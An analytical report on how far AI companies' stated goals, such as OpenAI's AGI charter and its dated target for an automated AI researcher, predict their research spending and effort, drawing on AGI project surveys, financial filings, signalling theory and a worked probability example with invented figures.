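# Stated organisational goals as predictors of AI research and development effort

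## What a stated goal can and cannot tell a forecaster

OpenAI's charter commits it to pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems could take over most of the work that people now do for pay, so the charter amounts to a public goal of substituting machines for human labour, even though OpenAI frames its mission as making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Other companies have similar goals. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that several American developers explicitly aim to outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks.

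The weight that an organisation's stated goals deserve in a forecast of AI development depends on the kind of statement and on exactly what the forecaster wants to predict.

### Aims, dated targets and resource pledges

A stated goal is an organisation's public or documented statement of what it intends to bring about. Some stated goals are aims, which have no date. OpenAI sets out an aim in its charter, where it writes that the timeline to AGI "remains uncertain". A dated target has a deadline and some description of what counts as success. *Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI post about its researchers' use of AI agents, gives March 2028 as the company's date for an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning under human supervision. A resource pledge promises inputs such as money, staff or computing power, but no particular result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks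 the industry, reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Outsiders can check a pledge against the company's accounts, if it publishes them, and a dated target once the date has passed. It is much harder to show that a company has not kept to an aim. Under its charter, OpenAI will count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to reach beneficial AGI. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and assist it. OpenAI could therefore drop its own AGI programme and still keep to the charter.

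The wording of a goal also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, points out that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. It also distinguishes between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects the economy. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, but a company could still meet the charter's definition in its own laboratory while almost everyone kept their job.

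An organisation achieves a goal only if it reaches the goal as it defined it when it made the statement. It also matters who judges whether the goal was met. OpenAI set a goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met it according to its own metrics.

### Two predictions in one

Expecting an organisation to build something because it has said it will combines two predictions. The first is that the stated goal will lead to research effort, meaning the money, people and computing power that the organisation puts into research and development. The second is that this effort will achieve the goal. A company can talk about a problem for years without spending much on it, or spend enormous sums and fail to solve it.

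A stated goal is likely to be better evidence that an organisation will make an effort than that the effort will succeed. Whether it makes the effort depends on its intentions and means, and an organisation knows its own intentions better than anyone else does, though it may not report them honestly. Whether the effort succeeds depends on how hard the problem is. A laboratory has private information about that too, since it sees its own results first, but nobody knows for certain how hard an unsolved problem will turn out to be.

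### Measuring research effort

Testing the link between goals and effort requires some measure of effort, and each of the obvious ones leaves out something large.

Spending is the easiest to find, at least for companies that sell shares to the public. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of that year and used less than a third of it to serve customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. But the filing treats computing power as "a single, shared resource" and does not disclose how Anthropic divides it among training, research and serving. An outsider also cannot see how much of the research money went towards any one goal.

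Headcount leaves out most of what AI developers spend. Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 costs at two Chinese developers found that staff made up about 15% of expenses at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai, while research computing made up 45% and 59%. Headcount also leaves out work done by AI agents. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time was still below the human total. It would be wrong to add the two together as if they were equal, because a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

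Computing power, or compute, comes closer to what AI laboratories consume. Outsiders often estimate it from the training runs of released models, which far understates it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that those final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These figures are in dollars, and a dollar spent on experiments probably buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training, because experimental runs leave chips idle more often.

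Total compute can also stay flat while its purpose changes. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, one of its latest models, for security reasons. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so the total barely changed.

The number of experiments is the measure closest to research itself. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the series began in January 2025. The company warns that such counts are hard to interpret. Its supply of compute grew over the same period, and as agents take over the easy tasks, progress comes to depend on the tasks they cannot do. A count also gives a trivial test the same weight as a major one, and outsiders see it only when the company chooses to publish it.

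### Why a goal and effort may go together

If companies with ambitious goals do turn out to make more effort, there are three possible explanations, and they have different implications.

The goal could cause the effort. A public goal may attract recruits and investors who want the same thing, and it gives managers an argument in budget disputes. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether setting a goal makes people work harder. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, gives roughly this kind of account in *Our principles*, where he explains "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" by the company's belief in a future of universal prosperity. This is weak evidence, because an executive who decided on the spending first and found the principles afterwards would write much the same thing.

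A stated goal could reveal a plan the organisation has already made. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to the filing that Tom's Hardware analysed, so a goal it announces today may reflect orders it placed last year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the same filing as making "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, the core of the business plan. By the time investors could read about this plan, Anthropic had signed up for roughly $800 billion of capacity. The statement gave outsiders useful new information, but it can hardly have caused contracts that came before it.

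The remaining possibility is that a third factor produces both the stated goal and the spending. A rich company racing its rivals will tend to talk ambitiously and spend heavily, even if neither causes the other. Sarma and colleagues see signs of this in AI, where firms may spend because they fear that a competitor will reach the goal first, and where a few very large companies hold a great deal of capital and have few comparably attractive places to invest it. The firms that invest most also often make the boldest claims about dates, so a forecaster who treats the claims and the spending as independent evidence is partly double counting.

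*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defined AGI labs as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, but also included Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research. Three years later, Patell and Guest cited a 2025 statement by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as an example of a developer openly pursuing such systems. Meta's effort seems to have come before its open statement. That order fits a revealed plan or a common cause better than a public goal that prompted the research, though Meta could have had the goal privately all along.

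A forecaster who knows nothing else about a company can use its stated goal as evidence whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters once the forecaster knows more or conditions change. If wealth and rivalry explain everything, the goal adds nothing to a forecast that already accounts for the company's budget and competitors, and the effort will shrink if investors pull out, even if the stated goal stays the same.

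### Cheap talk and costly statements

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. A stated goal is cheap talk if an organisation loses nothing by making or abandoning it, so an organisation that does not intend to follow through can make it as easily as one that does. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative, depending on whether the speaker has a reason to lie.

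Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer, Rayco, does not know, and has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. In the first case, each type of Sally prefers the job that suits her. With high ability she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, and with low ability she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. She will then tell the truth, and Rayco can believe her. In the second case, the only change is that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors performance closely. Both types then want Rayco to think their ability is high, so both will say it is, and the claim carries no information.

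In between, Sally may want Rayco to believe that she is only slightly better than she is. Farrell and Rabin draw on earlier work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that rough statements can stay believable in this situation when precise ones cannot. If Sally can only choose between broad categories such as "good" and "excellent", claiming the next one up may be too large an exaggeration to be worth the risk.

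Investors often have reason to doubt an AI company's stated goals, because nearly any company gains if investors think it ambitious. Statements to prospective staff may be more reliable, since a company that recruits people for a project it will not fund is likely to lose them. The same statement usually reaches both audiences, so it is hard to say how far to trust it.

A statement is more informative when the sender would lose something by going back on it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described four ways this can happen in a 2023 brief on AI. The sender can make a public promise that would hurt its reputation if broken. It can also take on a cost at the start that it can't recover, commit itself to costs in later instalments, or take on an upfront cost that it can recover over time, depending on what it does next. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021)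 tested all four in experiments and found that each can raise credibility when the costs are high. Recoverable costs could do so even when low.

Anthropic's contracts with Google and SpaceXAI have similar headline values, but their terms make only the Google contract very costly to abandon. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. The SpaceXAI deal is worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 Anthropic can leave it on 90 days' notice.

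Even the Google contract, a costly signal, is good evidence only that Anthropic will have a lot of compute. It is much weaker evidence that the company will devote the compute to automating research, because Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers instead. For a signal to distinguish a company that means to follow through from one that does not, it must be more costly for the one that does not.

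Even a sincere goal may stop reflecting an organisation's intentions over time. The standard theory of costly signals assumes that the sender's intentions stay fixed, but Patell and Guest object that decision-makers leave and those who stay change their minds. They write about governments, but the objection applies equally to a company with a target three years away.

### A worked example

The likelihood ratio of a statement is how many times more probable the statement is from an organisation that will follow through than from one that will not. Multiplying the odds of follow-through before the statement by this ratio gives the odds after it.

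Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a firm will put most of its research into automating human work. The figures here are invented. Out of 100 comparable firms, 10 will do this, so the prior chance is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Of the firms that will do it, 80% state the goal publicly. The forecast depends heavily on how many of the other 90 firms also state it.

| Invented figures, per 100 firms | If 20% of the other firms state the goal | If 60% of the other firms state the goal |
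|---|---|---|
| Firms that state the goal and follow through | 8 | 8 |
| Firms that state the goal and do not | 18 | 54 |
| Likelihood ratio of the statement | 4 | 1.33 |
| Chance of follow-through after a statement | 8 in 26, about 31% | 8 in 62, about 13% |
| Chance of follow-through after silence | 2 in 74, about 3% | 2 in 38, about 5% |

With a ratio of 4, the odds of follow-through rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, and the chance rises from 10% to about 31%. Follow-through is still less likely than not, because the firms that will not do it far outnumbered those that will to begin with. When 60% of the other firms make the same statement, the chance rises only from 10% to about 13%. The committed firms are the same in both columns, so the goal loses its value as evidence because more of the other firms state it.

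To predict achievement as well as effort, the forecaster also needs the chance that a firm which states the goal and makes the effort will succeed on time. A real estimate would start from how often organisations meet comparable targets. If that chance is 30%, also an invented figure, multiplying it by the 31% chance of effort gives about 9%. On-time success through that effort is therefore still unlikely, even though the statement tripled the chance of effort.

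The 9% leaves out the chance that a firm puts most of its research elsewhere but reaches the goal anyway, by buying the technology or as a by-product of other work. If 2% of the firms that state the goal without following through succeeded this way, the total would rise by a little over one percentage point, to nearly 11%. The 9% also covers only the firm's own success, and a rival that never announced anything might reach the goal first.

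## The aim of building general AI and the spending behind it

OpenAI shares its aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) with dozens of little-known organisations. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to list every active AGI project in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), and identified 45 in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 in 37 countries. The projects range from the hobbies of single programmers to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, so the surveys provide a rough test of whether the aim alone predicts how much research an organisation will do.

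### How the surveys found and coded projects

For his 2017 survey, Baum searched the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, earlier technical surveys, two online lists and the web. For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues added readers' suggestions, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (a site where programmers share code). This wider search explains nearly all of the apparent growth in the number of projects. With Baum's methods alone, they would have found 46 projects, one more than he found in 2017. When they searched again for projects active in 2017, that year's count rose from 45 to 70.

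A project counted as active if it had published a paper, blog post or website update in the last three years, even if the update showed no progress. Even by this lenient test, 13 of the 70 projects from 2017 were inactive by 2020.

Fitzgerald and colleagues listed a project only if it described itself as working on AGI or did research towards it. They included groups working on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, only if those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Nearly every project on the list therefore had the same aim, so Fitzgerald and colleagues separately classified why each one was pursuing it, counting only explicit statements by the project and its team. Of the 72 projects, 38 hoped to benefit humanity and 26 had intellectual goals such as advancing knowledge.

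Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 belonged at least partly to companies. Some of the other companies were marketing AGI as a business product without naming profit as a goal, and three explicitly rejected it. A company's omission of profit from its stated goals is therefore very weak evidence that it does not seek profit. Companies presumably choose which goals to publish partly by how they sound, which favours "benefiting humanity" over profit.

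### The same aim at very different scales

Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and another 23 had roughly five to 15. Only four had about 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two Swiss-based projects to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The largest project had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest, some of which were one person's side project. The gap in spending was probably even wider, since the biggest teams also had extensive computing resources.

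In 2020, the aim of building general AI was a decent sign that an organisation was doing some research, but a very poor guide to how much. About 74% of the projects on this list had a staff of 15 or fewer, and fewer than 6% were large.

Whether a project had a wealthy backer would have predicted its spending better than whether it aimed to build general AI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, Microsoft backed OpenAI, and governments helped to pay for both brain projects. But an ambitious aim may have attracted the backer, so the two predictors may not be independent.

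Even the link between stating the aim and doing any research is weaker than the list suggests. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out of their list of 72 many projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little or no other sign of doing so. Those statements appear to be empty, and a forecaster who hears a new company announce the aim does not know whether it will do the research. Some research also took place without public statements, as six projects were already active in 2017 but did not become publicly visible until later.

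### OpenAI's founding pledge

When OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015, it announced that its funders had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. From then until the end of 2021, the non-profit received $133.2 million in donations, about 13% of the $1 billion, according to federal tax filings. One of the funders it had named, YC Research, gave nothing. Another, Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that he had planned to give $100,000 but never did (The Indian Express, *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*). Elon Musk gave about $38 million (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*), more than a quarter of the total.

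It is hard to say whether anyone broke a promise, because the announcement gave no schedule and donors had less reason to give once OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019. But anyone who read "$1 billion" in 2015 as a forecast of research effort over the next six years would have been badly wrong. Outsiders know how much donors gave only because American charities have to file tax returns.

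### Which came first at OpenAI

By 2017, OpenAI probably already aimed to build AGI. Baum listed it among the three largest AGI projects that year, several months before OpenAI published its charter in April 2018. In the charter, OpenAI described a strategy that it had refined over the previous two years. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), however, presented the charter as a change of mission, from determining how AI could best serve humanity to building AGI.

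The large sums came afterwards. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, a post about its legal dispute with Musk, quotes Musk's own court filing as saying that OpenAI's founders grew concerned in 2017 that AGI would take more resources than a non-profit could raise from donations. OpenAI's finances support this concern. The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* reports Brockman's testimony that OpenAI's computing cost about $30 million in 2017. At that rate, all the donations OpenAI received up to 2021 would have paid for less than five years of computing, with nothing left for salaries.

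In 2019 OpenAI set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the purpose was "in particular to raise more capital" for building safe AGI. Fortune (2023) calls this a hybrid "capped profit" model, which limits how much investors can earn, and names Microsoft as a major investor.

This sequence is reasonably good evidence that the aim helped to cause the effort. Donations could have funded a laboratory that was content to do modest AI research, but the founders wanted to build something more expensive, so they changed their laboratory's structure. Brockman and Sutskever's account is weak evidence on its own, since they wrote it while trying to raise capital. The account of the founders' worries in 2017 is more persuasive because it also appears in a filing by someone who was suing them.

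### The growth of OpenAI's spending

The aim does much less to explain how large the effort became. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, nearly 1,700 times what it spent in 2017, which means spending grew about 2.3 times a year. Part of the 2026 money pays for serving ChatGPT's users, so spending on research alone grew by a different factor. The charter's definition of AGI did not change in those years, and a forecaster who read it in 2018 could have justified a guess of either $50 million or $50 billion a year.

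Audited accounts give a cleaner measure of research spending, though only for recent years. Zitron (2026) obtained OpenAI's accounts, which the Financial Times then verified, and reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. They show research and development spending of $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Jacobs points out in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that this exceeded the company's revenue in both years. Research and development still fell from about 63% to 56% of total costs, mostly because spending on sales and marketing rose fivefold.

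Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. Of that, $10.59 billion counted as research and development, which Zitron thinks was most likely the cost of training models. Treating an investor's stake in an AI company and the company's own research spending as separate signs of effort may therefore count some of the same dollars twice.

Research on this scale depends on investors continuing to pay for it. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In the third quarter it had an adjusted operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

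OpenAI's spending plans also change faster than its stated aim. In February 2026 it planned to spend roughly $600 billion on computing through 2030. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation to investors put the figure at $856 billion, an increase of more than 40% in five months. Forecasters could not have predicted that increase from the company's stated aim.

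### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose similarly. It tripled in 2025 to $7.33 billion, more than half of the company's operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), which draws on an early version of the prospectus. Anthropic spent more than that in the first six months of 2026, according to the version it filed in October 2026.

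The table compares OpenAI's audited figures from Zitron with those that Tom's Hardware took from Anthropic's filing. The research rows are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's figure is its whole research and development expense, including staff, while Anthropic's is an estimate of the computing power that went to training, research and its own use of Claude.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
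|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of revenue (largely serving customers) | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Research | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion |
| Research per dollar of revenue | $2.11 | $1.47 | about $1.03 | about $0.36 |

Anthropic's spending on research computing grew about fivefold in a year while its revenue grew fourteenfold, so it now spends much less on research computing for each dollar it earns. Anyone who measured commitment to building general AI by research's share of revenue would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had lost interest.

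Money does not seem to limit Anthropic's research at present. In his reading of the company's filing, Mowshowitz highlights that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. However, it is short of chips. According to the filing, customers want more computing than Anthropic can supply, so research and customers compete for the same hardware. Over the next year or two, delivery dates for chips already on order will probably predict its research effort better than its aims or its cash will.

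Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, and must pay about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. The Korea Times gives the same sum as planned spending for the coming year, which cannot be right for a company that spent $8.9 billion on computing in six months. The public filing redacts the company's own total. Higher estimates, of around $800 billion, include spending that Anthropic may never have to make.

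It is harder at Anthropic than at OpenAI to tell whether the aim or the spending came first, because Anthropic may have planned to have AI improve AI long before investors could read about it. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI, so competition probably explains at least part of both the plan and the spending.

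### Companies that did the research before they announced the aim

Meta was working on AGI years before it openly stated that aim in 2025. Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 survey of 72 AGI projects included one at the company, then called Facebook. This project, CommAI, was part of its AI research laboratory. It was not among the six largest, so it probably had no more than about 30 full-time staff.

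Meta is an imperfect example, because CommAI shows that one team had the aim before the whole company adopted it. We also have no dollar figure for Meta's early work here, so the evidence is more useful for establishing the order of events than the scale. But a forecaster who waited for Meta to declare the aim would have noticed its research several years late. The same approach would have missed Microsoft, which Schuett and colleagues also had to add to their list as an exception. Microsoft's own research group was already among the six largest AGI projects in 2020, and the company was also funding OpenAI.

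Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none, which they thought notable given how much money these companies had. A ranking based only on stated aims would have placed Amazon below a hobbyist with an AGI project on GitHub. Yet OpenAI named Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, as one of its funders in 2015, and Anthropic has now agreed to spend $110 billion on Amazon Web Services. A company can therefore be essential to other organisations' AGI research without having an AGI project of its own.

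A declared aim of building general AI is weak evidence that an organisation is making a large effort to do so. The lack of a declared aim is also weak evidence against such an effort, at least for a company that could afford to start quickly. It is stronger evidence for a small organisation, which would usually need to advertise its aim to attract money and staff.

### Is AGI too vague to guide research?

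Some researchers think that AGI is a bad aim. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term is too contested to help anyone choose good research goals. People who use the term often wrongly assume that they agree on what they are building. An experiment cannot easily count against such a vague goal, because researchers can interpret almost any result as progress towards it.

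Generality is part of the problem. It can mean handling many tasks, handling many kinds of data, or coping with situations absent from training. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list several other meanings. People who promise a "general" system can put off deciding what it is for, which becomes harder the longer they wait. They can also present choices about whose needs matter as purely technical, while the people affected and experts from other fields get little say.

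Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also worry about goals that win out because of money or luck rather than merit. They object to the economic definition in OpenAI's charter on these grounds. They cite press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That threshold is far more precise than the charter's definition, but it measures profit rather than performance relative to people. A system could outperform people at most work and earn little because rivals sold the same thing cheaply, or it could earn $100 billion from a narrow range of tasks.

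The 72 AGI projects in the 2020 survey took different approaches. They included simulations of the brain, computer models of human reasoning that university psychologists had developed over decades, and OpenAI's neural networks. Someone who knew only that a group wanted to build AGI could not have guessed which approach it was taking, or whether it needed a warehouse full of chips or a single desktop computer.

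Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals, with more people involved in choosing them and computing power spread more evenly among them. They consider the alternative of keeping AGI as the goal but defining it better, for instance with graded levels like those for self-driving cars. They concede that this might avoid some of the problems but doubt it would go far enough. People want AGI as a goal largely because it gives the field one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and the term would keep attracting hype however carefully researchers defined it.

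This is an argument about what the field ought to do, and even if it is entirely right, the aim could still have large effects on spending. A vague aim can have a practical advantage. Another critic, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that broad promises appeal to many different researchers and investors at once, since each can imagine a different use. They also survive disappointment better, because a company can change direction and keep the promise. He contrasts this with a narrow technology such as insulin, where a failure would be obvious and hard to recover from.

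OpenAI's history fits this. Its founders used the aim to justify a new structure and then raised very large sums. But Belsunces Gonçalves builds his case on statements by the best-known AGI companies, which are the ones that raised money. Most projects in the 2020 survey had equally broad aims but stayed very small. A broad aim may help an organisation that already has famous founders or strong results, but it does not bring in capital by itself.

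A broad aim attracts investors because it is flexible, but that flexibility is also its main weakness as evidence for a forecaster. A dated target, such as OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher, gives outsiders more to check.

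## OpenAI's dated target of an automated AI researcher

In a public livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to have an AI system that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and a "true" automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman warned that OpenAI might totally fail. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had an intern-level system.

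Altman offered the 2028 date partly in place of one for AGI. Asked when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become overloaded, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025). He said OpenAI's goal was to have an automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". So OpenAI set the deadline before it had defined the goal, and the deadline has since changed less than the definition.

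OpenAI was already working towards an automated researcher before it announced the two dates. A month before the livestream, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discussed an automated researcher as OpenAI's "bigger bet". The Information had also reported that OpenAI focused on its models' coding ability partly because code could help to automate research. The dates therefore mostly made an existing plan public, but they also let outsiders check whether OpenAI met its targets.

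### What OpenAI meant by an intern

In October 2025, OpenAI had barely defined the intern. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) described it as an "intern-level research assistant". Altman expected it to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, Pachocki described an intern that would use massive computation to speed up researchers' work significantly. None of these descriptions includes a task length or a success rate.

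Pachocki was more specific in March 2026, when he told MIT Technology Review that he was looking for a system to which people could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days" (Heaven 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). The table compares these versions of the target with the one OpenAI used when it announced success.

| Date | The intern (due September 2026) | The full researcher (due 2028) |
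|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Works at "intern level" and uses a great deal of computing to speed up researchers significantly | Completes large research projects independently |
| March 2026 | Takes on a small number of specific research problems by itself, including tasks that would take a person a few days | Consists of many agents and tackles problems too large or complex for people |
| September 2026 | Does clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

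The March version was easier to test because it specified a task length. By September, the wording had changed from "by itself" to "under human direction". This was probably only a small retreat, because Pachocki had already described a limited role for the intern in a podcast interview that spring, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He expected a person to give the intern a specific technical idea or a particular change to an evaluation. He did not expect that in 2026 anyone would be able to simply tell a system to improve the models.

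A more important change is that the September definition leaves out the speed-up. In the October version, the intern would make researchers significantly faster. The September definition covers only which tasks the system can carry out, so a system could meet it without saving anyone time if instructing the agent and checking its work took as long as doing the task. OpenAI does say that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but its definition doesn't require this. It also doesn't require any particular success rate, so a system that finished one in five multi-day tasks would arguably qualify.

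Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. That is a good reason to want an outside test, though it doesn't make the result false. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown offered some support for the result in July 2026, when he told Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern. Brown was speaking at a conference where OpenAI was promoting itself, so his remark is weak evidence. Palazzolo also expected human internships at OpenAI to be scarce. If the company does stop hiring interns, that will be better evidence than its statements, although companies also cut internships for other reasons.

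OpenAI has probably met the definition it published in September 2026, because that definition requires little. Nobody can tell whether it achieved the goal as stated in October 2025, because OpenAI gave no test for "intern-level".

### Whether the target organised the research

Heaven reported that the automated researcher would be OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years and would unite its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Companies can easily use such phrases, so they are less informative than what a company gives up to pursue a goal.

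Pachocki said in the podcast interview that mathematics had been the guiding goal for OpenAI's reasoning models, since it is easy to tell whether a model has solved a problem and there is always a harder one. By September 2026 he had other priorities. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it more, but chooses not to because he feels urgency about automated alignment research (using AI to work out how to make AI systems act as people intend) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

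He also said that OpenAI reserves a large part of its compute for the methods it thinks scale best, even when smaller projects could use the chips more efficiently at that moment. He thinks a laboratory without such a rule spreads its resources too thin. The rule fits a company that organises its research around a distant goal, but a company that isn't trying to build an automated researcher could sensibly adopt it too. OpenAI has not published how much compute goes to the automated researcher specifically.

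By September, the automated researcher was one of three north stars that Pachocki listed in his essay. The other two were to deliver the benefits of scientific progress and economic growth, and to give everyone a personal AGI. He called the automated researcher by far the most urgent.

He says OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he does not think the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate deep learning research, especially in the short term. The person in charge of the target therefore attributes the effort largely to competition, which makes the announcement weaker evidence than it first appears.

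### What the effort figures measure

OpenAI's effort data mostly concern coding agents, especially its own Codex. Researchers' use of these agents rose steeply between mid-August and October 2026. OpenAI published the October dollar amounts in a November update. The October figure for running time comes from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT.

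| Agent use at OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования* (2026) gives median spending of $162 a day for July, so the October figure is about 15 times higher.

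The dollar amounts are what an outside customer would pay, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. The dollar amounts also seem to exaggerate the growth in work. Between August and October, spending at the median and at the 90th percentile rose three- to fourfold, while running time rose by just over 80%. Researchers probably moved to more expensive models, or to tasks that use more tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per hour.

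eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) also points out that an agent's running time does not convert directly into an equivalent number of staff. An agent that watches a training run for eight hours presumably counts as a full workday, though a person would check the same run only occasionally while doing something else.

Evidence from researchers' behaviour is harder to inflate. OpenAI reported in September that posts to one of its main internal help channels had declined, and that to its knowledge the questions had not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Agents seem to have taken over a meaningful part of the work that knowledgeable colleagues used to do.

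OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep using the best coding agents for three months and, separately, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are only suggestive, but they are still striking because the staff compete with one another for compute.

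### Where people still do the work

In September OpenAI classified its agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. Output is a poor measure of planning, because a one-sentence decision about what to try next may lead to thousands of lines of code. Still, OpenAI's staff gave similar accounts. iXBT reports that post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. Researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

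People also have to rescue the agents, and up to July they did so in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's November figures count the tasks that agents complete on their own:

| Estimated time for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
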